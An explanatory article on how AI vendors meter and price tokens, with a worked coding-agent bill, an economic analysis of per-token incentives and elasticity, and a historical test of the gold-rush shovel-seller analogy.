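# Token pricing and the incentives of AI vendors: the shovel-seller analogy examined

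## How AI services are metered, priced and supplied

Companies that sell access to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, mostly charge by the token. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that the model reads or writes. The seller's revenue therefore rises with use, as it does when electricity is sold by the kilowatt-hour. Some vendors charge a fixed monthly subscription instead, and a few charge only when the software delivers an agreed result. Several large vendors moved business customers from flat fees towards per-token pricing during 2026.

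Critics compare AI vendors, and the chip makers that supply them, to the merchants who sold shovels in a gold rush. Those merchants earned money from every digger who bought a shovel, including those who found nothing. The comparison is about incentives, and whether a company that earns from use also gains when the user succeeds. That depends on what customers are billed for and who decides how large the bill gets.

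### Tokens and their prices

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a rough rule on its *Pricing* page that one token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. A 750-word memo is therefore about 1,000 tokens. The exact count varies because models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing*, a guide by the software vendor eesel AI, reports that the same text produces roughly 30% more tokens on recent Claude models than on those older than Opus 4.7. A customer can therefore pay more for the same memo even if the price per token stays the same.

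Input tokens are the text the model receives: the request, any attached documents and the conversation so far. Output tokens are the text the model generates. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that output tokens cost more than input tokens because the model has to produce them one at a time.

Cached tokens are input that the provider has processed before. When a request begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its stored work and charge a fraction of the input price. The provider charges extra to store the text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store it for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour.

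Reasoning tokens are the intermediate text a model generates before its final answer. Customers pay the output rate for all of these tokens, though they often see only a summary of them or nothing at all. Google, for instance, quotes an output price "including thinking tokens".

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, reduce such a bill to one line:

cost = U + cC + pO

Here U, C and O are the numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens. The formula counts the price of one uncached input token as 1, and on that scale a cached token costs c and an output token costs p. On the price lists the researchers consulted, c was between 0.025 and 0.1, and p was between 5 and 6. The formula leaves out the storage surcharge, which matters in the bill below.

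### A bill for a coding agent

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to work on software in many steps, opening files, editing them, running tests and trying again. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program resends the whole conversation at every step.

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) reports that one engineer used nearly one billion tokens across 752 tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over ten weeks in the summer of 2026. The table shows what the average task would cost at two price lists from November 2026. The rates for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's price page, *Flagship models*, and those for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, with Anthropic's usual surcharge for five-minute storage added. The figure in brackets is the price per million tokens.

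| Kind of token | Tokens per task | Cost, GPT-6 Astra | Cost, Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input, read again | 1,250,613 | $1.25 ($1.00) | $0.25 ($0.20) |
| Input written to the cache | 64,231 | $0.80 ($12.50) | $0.64 ($10.00) |
| Output, including reasoning | 4,812 | $0.24 ($50.00) | $0.19 ($40.00) |
| Other uncached input | 223 | under $0.01 ($10.00) | under $0.01 ($8.00) |
| Total | 1,319,879 | $2.30 | $1.09 |

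The calculation assumes that both models would have used the same number of tokens, and it leaves out subtasks the agent handed to separate copies of itself. It also slightly understates OpenAI's bill. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists doubled input and cache rates for prompts above 272,000 tokens, and late in the engineer's longer sessions the average call re-read about 372,000.

At OpenAI's prices, rereading old context makes up 54% of the bill and output only 10%. Without the cache discount, the same task would cost about $13.40. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among working programmers. It priced 4,265 sessions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, recorded by 43 developers, and attributed 59.5% of the cost to cached context, 29.2% to fresh input and 11.2% to output.

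At each step, the model processes all the earlier text in the conversation again. The text from the first step is reprocessed at every later step, the text from the second step one time fewer, and so on. If each step adds *a* tokens, *n* steps therefore involve reprocessing *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, a step that lengthened the conversation in Claude Code added about 1,700 tokens on average. Fifty such steps add about 86,000 tokens of new material and require the model to reprocess 2.1 million tokens.

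This cost depends heavily on the cache price. If cache writes cost 1.25 times the input price and cached reads cost a tenth of it, re-reading costs more in total than writing to the cache once a conversation passes 26 steps. If cached reads cost a fortieth of the input price, as they do for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, that happens after 101 steps. This is why re-reading falls to 23% of the bill in the right-hand column, while writing to the cache rises to 59%. Yang and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their experiments, where cached input made up 18–30% of the cost at a fortieth of the full price and 90–95% with no discount.

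Part of the cost of writing to the cache also comes from processing old text again. Stored text expires, often while the developer is reading the last answer or typing the next request, and the model must then reprocess the old conversation. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these cache misses led to 3.8 times as much processing as the new material did. If the engineer in the table worked in a similar way, most of the 64,231 tokens in the second row were old text too.

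### Where hidden reasoning weighs most

Reasoning makes up a small part of a coding agent's bill. In the Codex sessions, it accounted for 36.8 million of 90.1 million output tokens, or 41%. Applied to the GPT-6 Astra column, that share comes to about ten cents, or some 4% of the total. The share varies widely among other agents. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), which covers models working as agents on 50 tasks, reports that reasoning took between 11% and 64% of output for the 23 models whose share could be measured. The share had almost no correlation with how well a model did.

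Some agent programs also keep old reasoning in the conversation and send it again as input. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), this reasoning accounted for 82 of the 937 tokens that Claude Code added per step with one model, and 187 of 1,308 with another.

The bill for a single hard question is very different, because the model has no long history to read. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the usage record of one such call to an OpenAI model. The prompt had 130 tokens and the visible answer 326, but the customer also paid for 2,624 tokens of reasoning. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the call would cost 15 cents, 13 of them for reasoning. Across the benchmark runs in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens. When reasoning is hidden, customers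 cannot check the token count and so risk being billed incorrectly.

### From the employee to the chip maker

The person who types a request rarely pays for it, and the money passes through several companies. The table shows a common arrangement for a business customer.

| Party | What it decides | Whom it pays | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The task, the model, the reasoning effort | Usually nobody | Wages, sometimes standing |
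| Employer | Which tools to buy, budgets and limits | The application company or model provider | The value of the finished work |
| Application company | How much context each call carries | The model provider, by the token | A subscription fee or a mark-up on tokens |
| Model provider | Prices, and the habits it trains into the model | The cloud company, for computing | The price of each token |
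| Cloud company | How much computing to build and rent out | The chip maker, builders and utilities | Rent for computing, and sales of models |
| Chip maker | Chip designs, prices and supply | Its manufacturers | The price of each chip |

Some firms appear in several rows. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model it runs on, and Google builds models, runs a cloud and designs its own chips.

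Employees' habits affect the bill their employer pays. One is their choice of reasoning effort, which OpenAI offers at five levels on GPT-6 Astra, from low to max. Another is whether they open a new conversation for each task, since the engineer's context in the worked bill grew 5.3-fold over a session but only 1.4-fold within a single task. Anthropic says Claude Code costs businesses an average of about $13 per developer per active day, compared with $6 in *Manage costs effectively*, a 2025 version of the same guidance. The employer can set spending limits and see use in some detail. Anthropic's dashboard for business customers includes a leaderboard of staff by Claude Code usage. It also counts code produced with the tool's help, which is closer to a measure of value but does not show whether the code was worth having.

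The application company's influence is harder to see from outside. Its program decides which instructions, files and old messages go into every call. *What Does a Harness Buy?* compares Claude Code with a simpler program running on the same models. Claude Code cost 1.86 times as much on GLM-5.3-Flash, at the model developer's prices, but slightly less on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the difference in cost between the two programs depends on the model.

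An application company bears the cost of heavy use when it charges a flat fee instead of passing on the token charge. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, moved to usage-based pricing on 1 June 2026. Information Age quoted one user whose monthly bill had risen from US$25 to US$750, and another who reported a rise from US$50 to US$3,000. These complaints come from heavy users and do not show the average, but they give an idea of how much use a flat fee had been covering.

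The model provider sets the prices and counts the tokens. Its training also influences how many tokens a model uses, by affecting how long the model reasons and how often it reopens the same file. No one sets the exact number in advance. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 programming problems and found that one run could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem, although a factor of two was more usual. The models' forecasts of their own token use had a correlation of 0.39 at best with actual use. The customer pays for the tokens even if the run fails.

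Cloud companies can earn from the same request in two ways, by renting computers to the model provider and by selling the model to the customer. Anthropic describes two arrangements for the sale. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the service and bills the customer. On two other services, sold through the Amazon and Microsoft marketplaces, Anthropic prices the tokens itself and converts the total into one-cent units. The cloud bill shows all these units on a single line, so customers have to check Anthropic's own console to see how much they spent on re-reading.

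The chip maker is the supplier furthest from the user. It earns money when a cloud company or model provider buys processors, before those processors produce any tokens for customers. Its later sales depend on whether buyers expect demand to last.

### Cost, margin and who acts for whom

Marginal cost is what a seller spends to supply one more unit. For a provider with idle machines, another thousand tokens cost little more than the electricity used to produce them. Once the machines are full, extra tokens displace another customer's or require new hardware. When customers pay by the token, each extra token adds to the provider's profit as long as its price exceeds its marginal cost, whether the task succeeds or fails. Under a flat fee, an extra token adds cost but no revenue. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying the service. A provider that spends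 $6 on computing to sell $10 of tokens has a gross margin of 40%.

A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another who cannot fully observe what it does. (The "agent" here is a person or firm, not a coding agent.) An employee who picks the most expensive model spends the employer's money, and the employer may not know whether a cheaper one would have been good enough. The provider is in a similar position to the employee, because its model determines how much reasoning a question receives and, as Wang and colleagues point out, the provider alone reports the usage. In the worked example, the employer can check the bill's arithmetic against the price list, but would find it much harder to establish whether the task needed 1.3 million tokens.

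## The gold-rush analogy and what the history shows

In the shovel-seller analogy, a merchant earns money whether or not the miners find gold. The merchant's income depends on how many miners come, not on how well they do, so the merchant has a reason to promote the rush even to people who would do better at home. Applied to AI, the argument is that a company selling chips or tokens gains from use of any kind, and so has a reason to encourage use that is not worth what customers pay for it.

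The usual model for this argument is the California gold rush, which economic historians have studied closely enough to test the argument. The rush began after James Marshall, a carpenter, found gold on 24 January 1848 at a sawmill he was building for the landowner John Sutter. According to *A Golden State* (Rawls and Orsi, 1999), California then had about 10,000 people, not counting Native Americans. By 1852 it had more than 220,000. *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright, 2012) estimates that between 1.9% and 3.1% of American-born men aged 20 to 40 were in California by the end of 1850.

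### What miners and other migrants earned

The best evidence on who profited comes from Clay and Jones's *Migrating to Riches?* (2008), which combines newly collected records from the 1850 and 1852 censuses with an existing public sample of the 1850 census. Age, literacy, and the distance and latitude of a person's home state all affected the decision to go to California. Miners' economic gains were generally small or zero, while people in other occupations made large gains.

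This supports the analogy, with some reservations. "Non-miners" includes carpenters, clerks and hired labourers as well as merchants, so the result shows that serving the rush paid better than mining, but not that shopkeeping in particular did. People who opened businesses may also have arrived with more money or skill than those who mined. A census taken in California also misses anyone who had already left. Clay and Wright point out that recorded arrivals were up to 50% higher than the 1852 population, which suggests that many newcomers had left by then. The historian Oscar Lewis estimated that fewer than one gold seeker in twenty returned home richer, as Rawls and Orsi report.

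The average California miner's take roughly halved between 1848 and 1851 because the number of miners grew faster than the amount of gold they dug. In 1848 a miner took about $20 of gold a day, when a skilled artisan in the eastern United States earned $1.50. About 6,000 miners had dug $10 million of gold by the end of that year, or some $1,700 each. In 1851 around 100,000 miners dug just over $80 million, or some $800 each. These figures are rough. American Heritage reports another estimate, by the historian Hubert Howe Bancroft, of about $600 per miner in 1849 and 1850. Prices were also far higher in California, where a loaf of bread cost 50 to 75 cents, compared with five cents in the East.

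A merchant whose sales followed the total amount of gold would have seen the market grow eightfold over the same three years. The merchants' interests diverged from the miners' in this way, although both still depended on there being gold to find.

Wages show what people could earn from the rush without digging. *Wages in California during the Gold Rush* (Margo 2000) uses 5,753 civilian pay records from army forts in California, adjusted for location, season and type of work. The last column of the table gives labourers' wages divided by wholesale prices.

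| Period | Labourer, per day | Artisan, per day | Clerk, per month | Labourer's real wage (1860 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 to February 1848 | $1.00 | – | – | 27 |
| March to May 1848 | – | $3.83 | $83.33 | – |
| 1849 | $7.17 | $12.01 | $210.33 | 165 |
| 1850 | $4.20 | $6.42 | $194.35 | 96 |
| 1852 | $3.32 | $5.06 | $143.41 | 97 |
| 1860 | $2.62 | $4.08 | $121.11 | 100 |

A labourer's real wage in 1849 was about six times what it had been before gold was discovered. Margo explains the rise with a model in which people divide their time between digging and other work. When gold is easy to find, employers have to match what a worker could expect to earn by digging. As migrants arrive, each digger's expected share falls, and wages fall with it.

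Wages are therefore a rough guide to what an ordinary miner could hope to earn. At the 1851 wage of $3.48 a day, a labourer who worked 26 days a month would have earned about $1,090 in a year, while the average miner dug $800 of gold. The comparison is inexact because few labourers found work every day and many miners took other jobs in summer, when mining was slack. But it fits the finding that mining paid no better than the alternatives, and often worse.

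The rush also brought lasting gains beyond those to miners and merchants. In 1860 a labourer's real wage was still 3.7 times its level before the rush. Margo attributes this to the capital that flowed into California and to the state's new ties with the high-wage economy of the northern United States. Although the average miner's returns were low, the rush did more than transfer wealth from miners to merchants.

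### How safe the merchants were

A merchant who sold a shovel for cash kept the money whatever the miner found, but staying in business was harder. *Discounting gold* (Tiemann, 2021) describes how miners often paid in gold dust, which merchants weighed on the counter. A newcomer could buy a first outfit from savings, but later purchases depended on finding gold. When the gold near a camp ran out, the miners left and storekeepers lost their customers.

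Merchants also had to guess future demand. California imported nearly everything, and a ship from the East Coast took five to eight months to sail round Cape Horn. Margo's wholesale price index fell 40% between 1850 and 1851, then rose 31% the next year. A merchant who ordered goods at 1850 prices could have found them selling for far less when they landed.

Competition narrowed margins too. San Francisco's bankers bought gold dust from miners and sent it east to the US Mint to be coined, which typically brought them $17.50 to $17.70 an ounce. In early 1850 one banker reported a market price of around $16. According to Tiemann, rival buyers pushed up the price paid to miners until a group of bankers agreed in 1851 to pay $17, and before long $17.40. At $17.40, the bankers had 10 to 30 cents an ounce left to cover freight, insurance and profit.

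Merchants nevertheless behaved as though the number of miners mattered to them. In April 1850 the California legislature imposed a licence fee of $20 a month on miners who were not US citizens. The fee, together with threats of violence, drove about 10,000 Mexican miners out of the state that summer, according to Rawls and Orsi. Merchants and newspaper editors protested, and the legislature repealed the fee in 1851, then brought it back in 1852 at $3 a month. Clay and Wright conclude that the so-called "mining interest" consisted largely of merchants, developers and equipment makers, who stood to gain from more mining. The episode does not fully show whether merchants cared about the number of miners or about how much miners had to spend, because the fee also took money that could have been spent in shops.

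### Samuel Brannan's promotion of the rush

Samuel Brannan is the standard example of a merchant who promoted the rush. He published the *California Star*, one of San Francisco's two newspapers, and in autumn 1847 he opened a store at Sutter's Fort, in what is now Sacramento. PBS's *Samuel Brannan* recounts that he visited the mines in early May 1848, planned a second store, and then carried a bottle of gold to San Francisco and shouted the news as he stepped off the ferry. By mid-June, three-quarters of the town's men had left. His store later sold up to $5,000 of goods a day.

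Popular versions disagree about the date and place. RealClearHistory's *Samuel Brannan* dates his walk through San Francisco to late February or early March, while the Bill of Rights Institute has him running through Sacramento. May in San Francisco is more likely, since Clay and Wright also give that date and it fits the timing of the exodus. Both San Francisco newspapers had reported the discovery in March, with little effect.

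The claim that Brannan started the rush is more doubtful. RealClearHistory argues that he could not have, because news travelled too slowly. The story reached New York's front pages only in August, and President Polk did not address Congress about it until December. The delay is good evidence that Brannan's shouting did not cause the migration from the East, but weaker evidence about San Francisco, where fewer than a thousand people lived and news could spread within a day.

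Even in California, other people were spreading the news. Margo describes teamsters and travellers carrying it from the mill to nearby settlements, and ships taking it to Honolulu and along the coast. The news reached Monterey in early May, where a resident named James Carson dismissed it as humbug until he saw a sack of nuggets on 10 May. Brannan's newspaper helped spread the story further, and 2,000 copies of a special edition had reached Missouri by the end of July. But official army reports led Polk to confirm the discovery.

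Brannan probably hastened the local rush and certainly profited from it, but people would have learned of the gold without him. The gold he advertised was real, and output kept growing for several years. He had come back from the mines convinced that Californians could not dig it all out in fifty years. But someone deciding whether to come needed to know each digger's likely share, which shrank as more people arrived. An AI vendor's advertising can likewise be accurate about what a model can do and still be a poor guide to what a particular buyer will gain.

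Brannan also persuaded some Mormon miners to pay him a percentage of their income in return for his efforts to secure legal title to the goldfields, which he never obtained. His income from this arrangement rose with the amount of gold they found, whether or not he secured the title.

He later lost the fortune through other investments and a divorce. He put money into land and a resort at Calistoga, in the Napa Valley, and built a railway to it that attracted too few passengers to make a profit. When his wife divorced him in 1870, he had to sell his property when California's economy was doing badly. By 1887 he was selling pencils door to door. RealClearHistory reports that a payment from the Mexican government allowed him to clear his debts before he died in 1889. PBS reports that he left his children a few dollars each.

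### Levi Strauss and the miners' trousers

Levi Strauss, the other merchant who often appears in the analogy, was a wholesaler of dry goods, such as cloth and clothing. He arrived in San Francisco in 1853, after the steepest rise and fall in wages, to open a branch of his family's New York business. He sold to general stores and men's outfitters, which then sold to miners. People who use the analogy usually describe him as a tailor who made his fortune by sewing trousers for gold miners out of tent canvas, but Lynn Downey, the historian of Levi Strauss & Co. for 24 years, calls this story "pure fabrication" in True West.

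The riveted trousers came twenty years later. Panek (2024), in *The Truth — and Exaggerations — of LS&Co*, uses records from a patent dispute to credit the idea to Jacob Davis, a tailor in Reno, Nevada, who was a customer of the firm. A woman had asked Davis for work trousers for her husband, and he strengthened them with the rivets he was using on horse blankets. Davis proposed a joint patent in 1872, and he and the company received it on 20 May 1873. The buyers included miners, ranchers, lumberjacks and railway workers.

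Strauss prospered in an economy the gold rush created. But his best-known product served a broad market of working people long after the rush ended, and they had good reason to buy it again. His career is therefore weak evidence that sellers get rich while their customers fail.

### From the shovel to the metered tool

Miners did badly partly for reasons that do not apply to AI. Clay and Wright describe gold mining as a race for a limited number of rich deposits, so each newcomer left less for the others. A coding agent does not become less useful to one company when another uses it, although competition may force both to pass the savings on to their customers. The miners' poor returns are therefore not evidence that token buyers will lose money. The analogy is more useful for explaining sellers' incentives, which depend on what they charge for.

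| Seller | What the buyer pays for | If the work takes longer | If the buyer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shovel merchant | A tool, once | Earns nothing more from the shovel | Keeps the money but loses later sales |
| Chip maker | A processor, once | Earns more only if the buyer orders more processors | Keeps the money but loses the next order |
| Cloud company | Time on a processor | Earns more rent | Must find another tenant for the machine |
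| Provider charging by the token | Each token read or written | Earns more from the same task | Loses all further revenue from that buyer |

Of the three AI sellers, a chip maker is the most like the shovel merchant. Its processors are durable, so after a boom, those that disappointed buyers no longer need can end up on the second-hand market and compete with new ones.

By buying that tool and renting it out, a cloud company takes on some of the user's risk, because the user can stop renting while the company still owns the machine. Brannan's railway is a better comparison than his store, because he had to build the line before he knew how many people would use it. A long rental contract moves some of the risk back to the user.

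A provider that charges by the token has an incentive that the shovel merchant lacked. Suppose each attempt at a task costs the customer *c* and succeeds with probability *q*, and the customer keeps trying until one works. If the attempts are independent, the customer needs 1/*q* of them on average, so the average bill for a finished task is *c*/*q*.

The average coding-agent task in the worked bill cost $2.30 at OpenAI's prices. If that is the price of one attempt and 80% of attempts succeed, a finished task costs $2.88 on average. If only 50% succeed, it costs $4.60, and the provider collects 60% more revenue per finished task for a less reliable tool. A gold-rush merchant who had already sold a shovel earned nothing more when the digging took longer.

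But customers can stop buying. If a finished task is worth *V* to the customer, another attempt is worth buying only when *q* × *V* is greater than *c*. For a task worth $4, an attempt is worth $3.20 with the reliable tool and $2.00 with the unreliable one. A customer who knew the success rates would pay $2.30 for an attempt with the reliable tool but not with the unreliable one. The provider can therefore earn more from failed attempts only when the task is valuable enough to justify retrying, or when the customer does not yet know how often the tool fails. Even then, the provider could lose the customer to a rival with a better tool.

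Finding out how well a tool works can be expensive. Clay and Wright note that miners could learn whether a claim was worth working only by digging and washing the gravel, and that they usually stayed just long enough to find out. A company testing an AI tool on its own work is in a similar position. Under per-token pricing, it pays throughout the test, so the provider earns revenue even if the company then decides to stop.

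The gold rush had repeat sales too. Miners had to eat, so a storekeeper sold more flour the longer a search went on. In this respect, an AI provider is more like a flour seller than a shovel seller. But a miner could eat only so much, and the storekeeper had little influence over that amount. A provider influences how many tokens its model uses, and the customer may have no easy way to tell how many the task required.

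The miner also paid for his own supplies, so he felt the cost of a bad claim directly. When an employer pays for an AI tool, the employees using it may be the first to notice that it is not helping, and the employer may take longer to find out. This can delay the decision to stop buying, even though the employer can in theory stop at any time.

Providers are miners as well as shovel sellers. Anthropic, for instance, has to win customers for Claude Code as well as for its tokens. A provider must pay for computing and develop models before it knows how much revenue they will bring. If customers do not find profitable uses, it may not recover its costs.

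A chip maker or cloud company that invests in its customers also takes on some of this risk. If a customer fails, the supplier may still receive payment for the equipment or computing it supplied, but it loses money on the investment.

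## When paying per token ties revenue to user value

The case for per-token pricing rests on four premises: users buy only tokens that are worth their price, can judge that worth, choose how many to buy, and pay for them themselves. If all four hold, a provider can raise its revenue only by supplying something that customers value at least as much as what they pay for it, so its wish to sell more tokens does no harm.

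Commentators disagreed in 2026 about how closely revenue from per-token pricing reflects value to users. CNBC reported on 17 April that token counts may greatly overstate demand, partly because some employers had begun to judge staff by how many tokens they used. According to DigitalToday's summary, CNBC presented Anthropic's switch from a flat business fee to usage-based charges as preparation for demand that might not last. A metered bill should be a better guide to demand than a token count, because someone has to decide that the use is worth paying for.

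*Enterprises need better AI value metrics and vendors need better pricing models* (Constellation Research, 2026) describes a customer revolt over AI pricing. It cites Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, who has campaigned against AI developers' "token-happy models" and wants businesses to run their own. Constellation Research agrees with him but notes that he has a commercial interest in saying so. The dispute is about how much a customer's bill reveals about what the tokens were worth to them.

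### A user who chooses how much to buy

Suppose, for example, that *n* million tokens are worth 2√*n* dollars to a user, and the provider charges $1 per million. The first million tokens are worth $2, the second 83 cents and the third 64 cents. The marginal value, or the value of one more token, is 1/√*n* dollars per million tokens. It falls to the price when *n* is 1, so the user buys 1 million tokens, pays $1 for $2 of value and keeps a surplus of $1.

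If the provider improves its model so that *n* million tokens are worth 4√*n* dollars, the same user buys 4 million, pays $4 and receives $8 of value. In both cases, revenue is half the value the user receives. The exact fraction depends on the square-root formula, but a provider in this position earns more by making its tokens more useful.

Now suppose the provider decides how many tokens the original job takes, and the user can only accept or refuse. The provider sets *n* at 3.9 million. Each million tokens costs it $0.90 to supply.

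| | User chooses the amount | Provider sets the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 million | 3.9 million |
| Value to the user | $2.00 | $3.95 |
| Payment | $1.00 | $3.90 |
| User's surplus | $1.00 | $0.05 |
| Provider's cost | $0.90 | $3.51 |
| Provider's profit | $0.10 | $0.39 |
| Joint gain | $1.10 | $0.44 |

The user still gains 5 cents and may still buy, even though most of the tokens are worth less than their price. The provider's profit almost quadruples, but the joint gain (the user's surplus plus the provider's profit) falls by 60%, because the extra 2.9 million tokens cost $2.61 to produce and are worth $1.95 to the user.

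### What the argument takes for granted

Some evidence suggests that customers cut back when use stops being worth its price. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, showing that the top 1% of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. This group accounts for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. The share of use going to the most advanced models also fell, from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Customers seem to be looking for savings, although the drop in spending could reflect lower token prices as well as less use.

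But people also pay for things they turn out not to need. Vincent Gusdorf, who leads AI analysis at the credit-rating agency Moody's, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI makes it very easy to create such things. Willingness to pay reflects only the value a buyer expects when making a request, so someone may pay for a report or program that nobody ends up using.

Customers could learn from such mistakes over time if they can judge what they received. DigitalToday reports that Jen Stave of Harvard Business School's AI lab spoke to 12 chief technology and information officers, and all of them had difficulty calculating the return on their AI spending. The sample is small, but these officers are the people best placed to know that return.

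Customers can also judge a whole purchase more easily than the last part of it. In the right-hand column of the table, tokens are worth $1.01 per million on average, but the last few are worth only about 51 cents per million. A customer who compares the total bill with the total benefit would approve the purchase. To find the waste, the customer would have to run the same job with fewer tokens and compare the results, and that comparison is expensive because runs of the same task vary widely.

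Users only partly choose how many tokens they use, because much of the total depends on how the model does the work. Jenkins, of the software company Maxio, told Fortune (2026) in August that "a lot of times it's the agent's own mistakes that's burning your money". He also described approving one suggestion after another until the conversation had led somewhere he did not want to go. By that account, he agreed to each step but never chose the total.

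The default setting matters too. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a provider that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning, knowing how the user will respond. The user can accept the default, change it or leave. More reasoning improves accuracy but costs more and takes longer. The paper proves that the default affects the amount of reasoning only if users value the convenience of leaving it alone. Otherwise, every user who stays ends up with the amount that suits them best. Experiments with two small models support the assumed link between tokens and accuracy, but do not test how people respond to defaults.

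A small inconvenience can let the provider sell many more tokens than the user would choose. In the square-root example, suppose that changing the default costs the user 10 cents' worth of trouble. The user will accept any default that leaves a surplus of at least 90 cents, so the provider can set it at 1.73 million tokens and increase its profit by 73%. Even one cent's worth of trouble allows a default 21% above the user's preferred amount. Close to that amount, extra tokens are worth nearly what they cost, so the user loses little by accepting them, while the provider earns its full margin on each one.

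The remaining premise, that users pay for their own usage, often fails at work, where employees spend their employer's money. In CNBC's piece, Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the data company Databricks, pointed out, as an extreme example, that sending the same query to ten places costs a lot and produces nothing. Under metered billing, all ten queries would count as demand.

### Whether providers gain from using fewer tokens

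A provider could train its models to finish tasks with fewer tokens. Whether that would pay depends on price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought for each 1% change in price. If a task needs half as many tokens at the same price per token, it costs half as much, so customers ask for more tasks.

Suppose each task comes to use half as many tokens while the price per token stays the same. If the elasticity of demand is 2, customers ask for four times as many tasks, so the provider sells twice as many tokens and its revenue doubles. If the elasticity is 0.5, customers ask for only 1.41 times as many tasks, and revenue falls by about 29%. In general, halving the tokens per task multiplies revenue by 2^(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity. The provider gains if ε is above one and loses if it is below. Profit changes in the same proportion, because the margin on each token stays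 the same.

The user in the square-root example has an elasticity of 2. If the provider halves the tokens needed for the same work, this user buys 2 million tokens instead of 1 million, and the user's surplus rises from $1 to $2. The provider's profit rises from 10 to 20 cents. A 50% price cut would give the user the same $2 surplus and the provider the same $2 revenue, but the provider would have to supply 4 million tokens at a cost of $3.60, losing $1.60. Greater efficiency can therefore increase the provider's profit even when an equivalent price cut would cause a loss.

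The Jevons effect, or Jevons paradox, occurs when greater efficiency in using a resource increases total consumption of it. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. For tokens, the effect requires an elasticity above one, which is also the condition for spending to rise after a price cut. Writers on AI also use the name when lower token prices lead to more use, but that happens at any elasticity above zero.

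The available estimates do not show clearly whether the elasticity is above or below one. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) give preliminary estimates of short-run elasticities just above one and conclude that there is limited scope for Jevons effects. At an elasticity of 1.1, halving the tokens per task would raise revenue by only 7%. The long-run response could be larger, since businesses need time to build products around cheaper AI.

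*State of AI* (2026), a study of use on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5–0.7% more. This is weak evidence about what would happen if one model became cheaper to use, because expensive models are often better, which helps explain why customers use them despite the price. If the same relationship did hold for a single model, halving its tokens per task would cut the revenue from it by almost half.

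Market totals, by contrast, can overstate how much use responds to price. In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, the investor Tunguz (2026) reports that token use among a panel of Ramp's customers grew 11.1-fold while their spending grew 4.7-fold. Spending per token therefore fell by about 58%. If lower prices had caused all the growth in use, the elasticity would be about 2.8. But better models and new kinds of agents would have increased use even at unchanged prices, so the true figure is probably lower.

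Dubach (2026) argues in *Jevons Paradox in AI* that token volumes are rising about as fast as prices are falling, so cheaper tokens do not increase revenue by themselves. By his account, Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, but prices have fallen almost as fast. The increase in spending in Ramp's panel does not refute his argument, because it could have come from new uses.

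It is also unclear whether cheaper tokens lead developers to use more of them per task. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents used an average of 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, as the price for a given quality fell. Its estimates of the price elasticity ranged from −0.12 to +0.19 depending on the statistical method, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. More capable models were handling more complex work, and the data could not separate that from the effect of price.

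### When capacity is scarce

The calculations so far assume that the provider can supply every token customers want. A provider without enough computing capacity has to turn some customers away, so it can sell the tokens it saves on one task to someone else.

Suppose a provider can produce 100 million tokens a day and charges $1 per million. Customers want 150 million, and their price elasticity of demand is 0.5. If the provider halves the tokens each task needs, demand falls to about 106 million. The provider still sells all 100 million for $100, and its customers get twice as much work done. If customers had wanted only 80 million tokens, the same improvement would have cut its daily revenue from $80 to about $57.

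Scarcity also removes the direct gain from making tasks longer. With 39 million tokens to sell, the provider in the square-root example could serve ten users at 3.9 million each or 39 users at 1 million each. Its profit is $3.90 either way, but the joint gain is $4.40 with ten users and $42.90 with 39. The 39 satisfied users are also more likely to return.

This argument assumes that customers are queuing at the current price. A provider with no rivals could instead raise its price until demand matched its capacity. In the example with 150 million tokens of demand, that price would be $2.25 per million before the improvement and about $1.13 after it, so daily revenue would fall from $225 to about $113. A provider that is small compared with the market is less exposed to this loss, because the tokens it saves barely affect the market price.

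In April 2026, Anthropic's position resembled the queue. Evans (2026) describes more frequent outages, tighter limits and a series of price increases as software engineers began to use coding agents. Anthropic also stopped subscribers from running OpenClaw, an independent agent program, on their flat-fee plans. In *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*, Tangermann (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Anthropic gave priority to customers of its own products and its per-token service.

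Some of this scarcity was deliberate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an interviewer in February that he accepted the risk of not meeting all demand because buying too much computing capacity could bankrupt the company (Fortune, 2026). Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, responded to growing demand by raising its token prices 83% in early 2026, and analysts at JP Morgan concluded that customers would pay more for valuable work such as coding (Fast Company Middle East, 2026).

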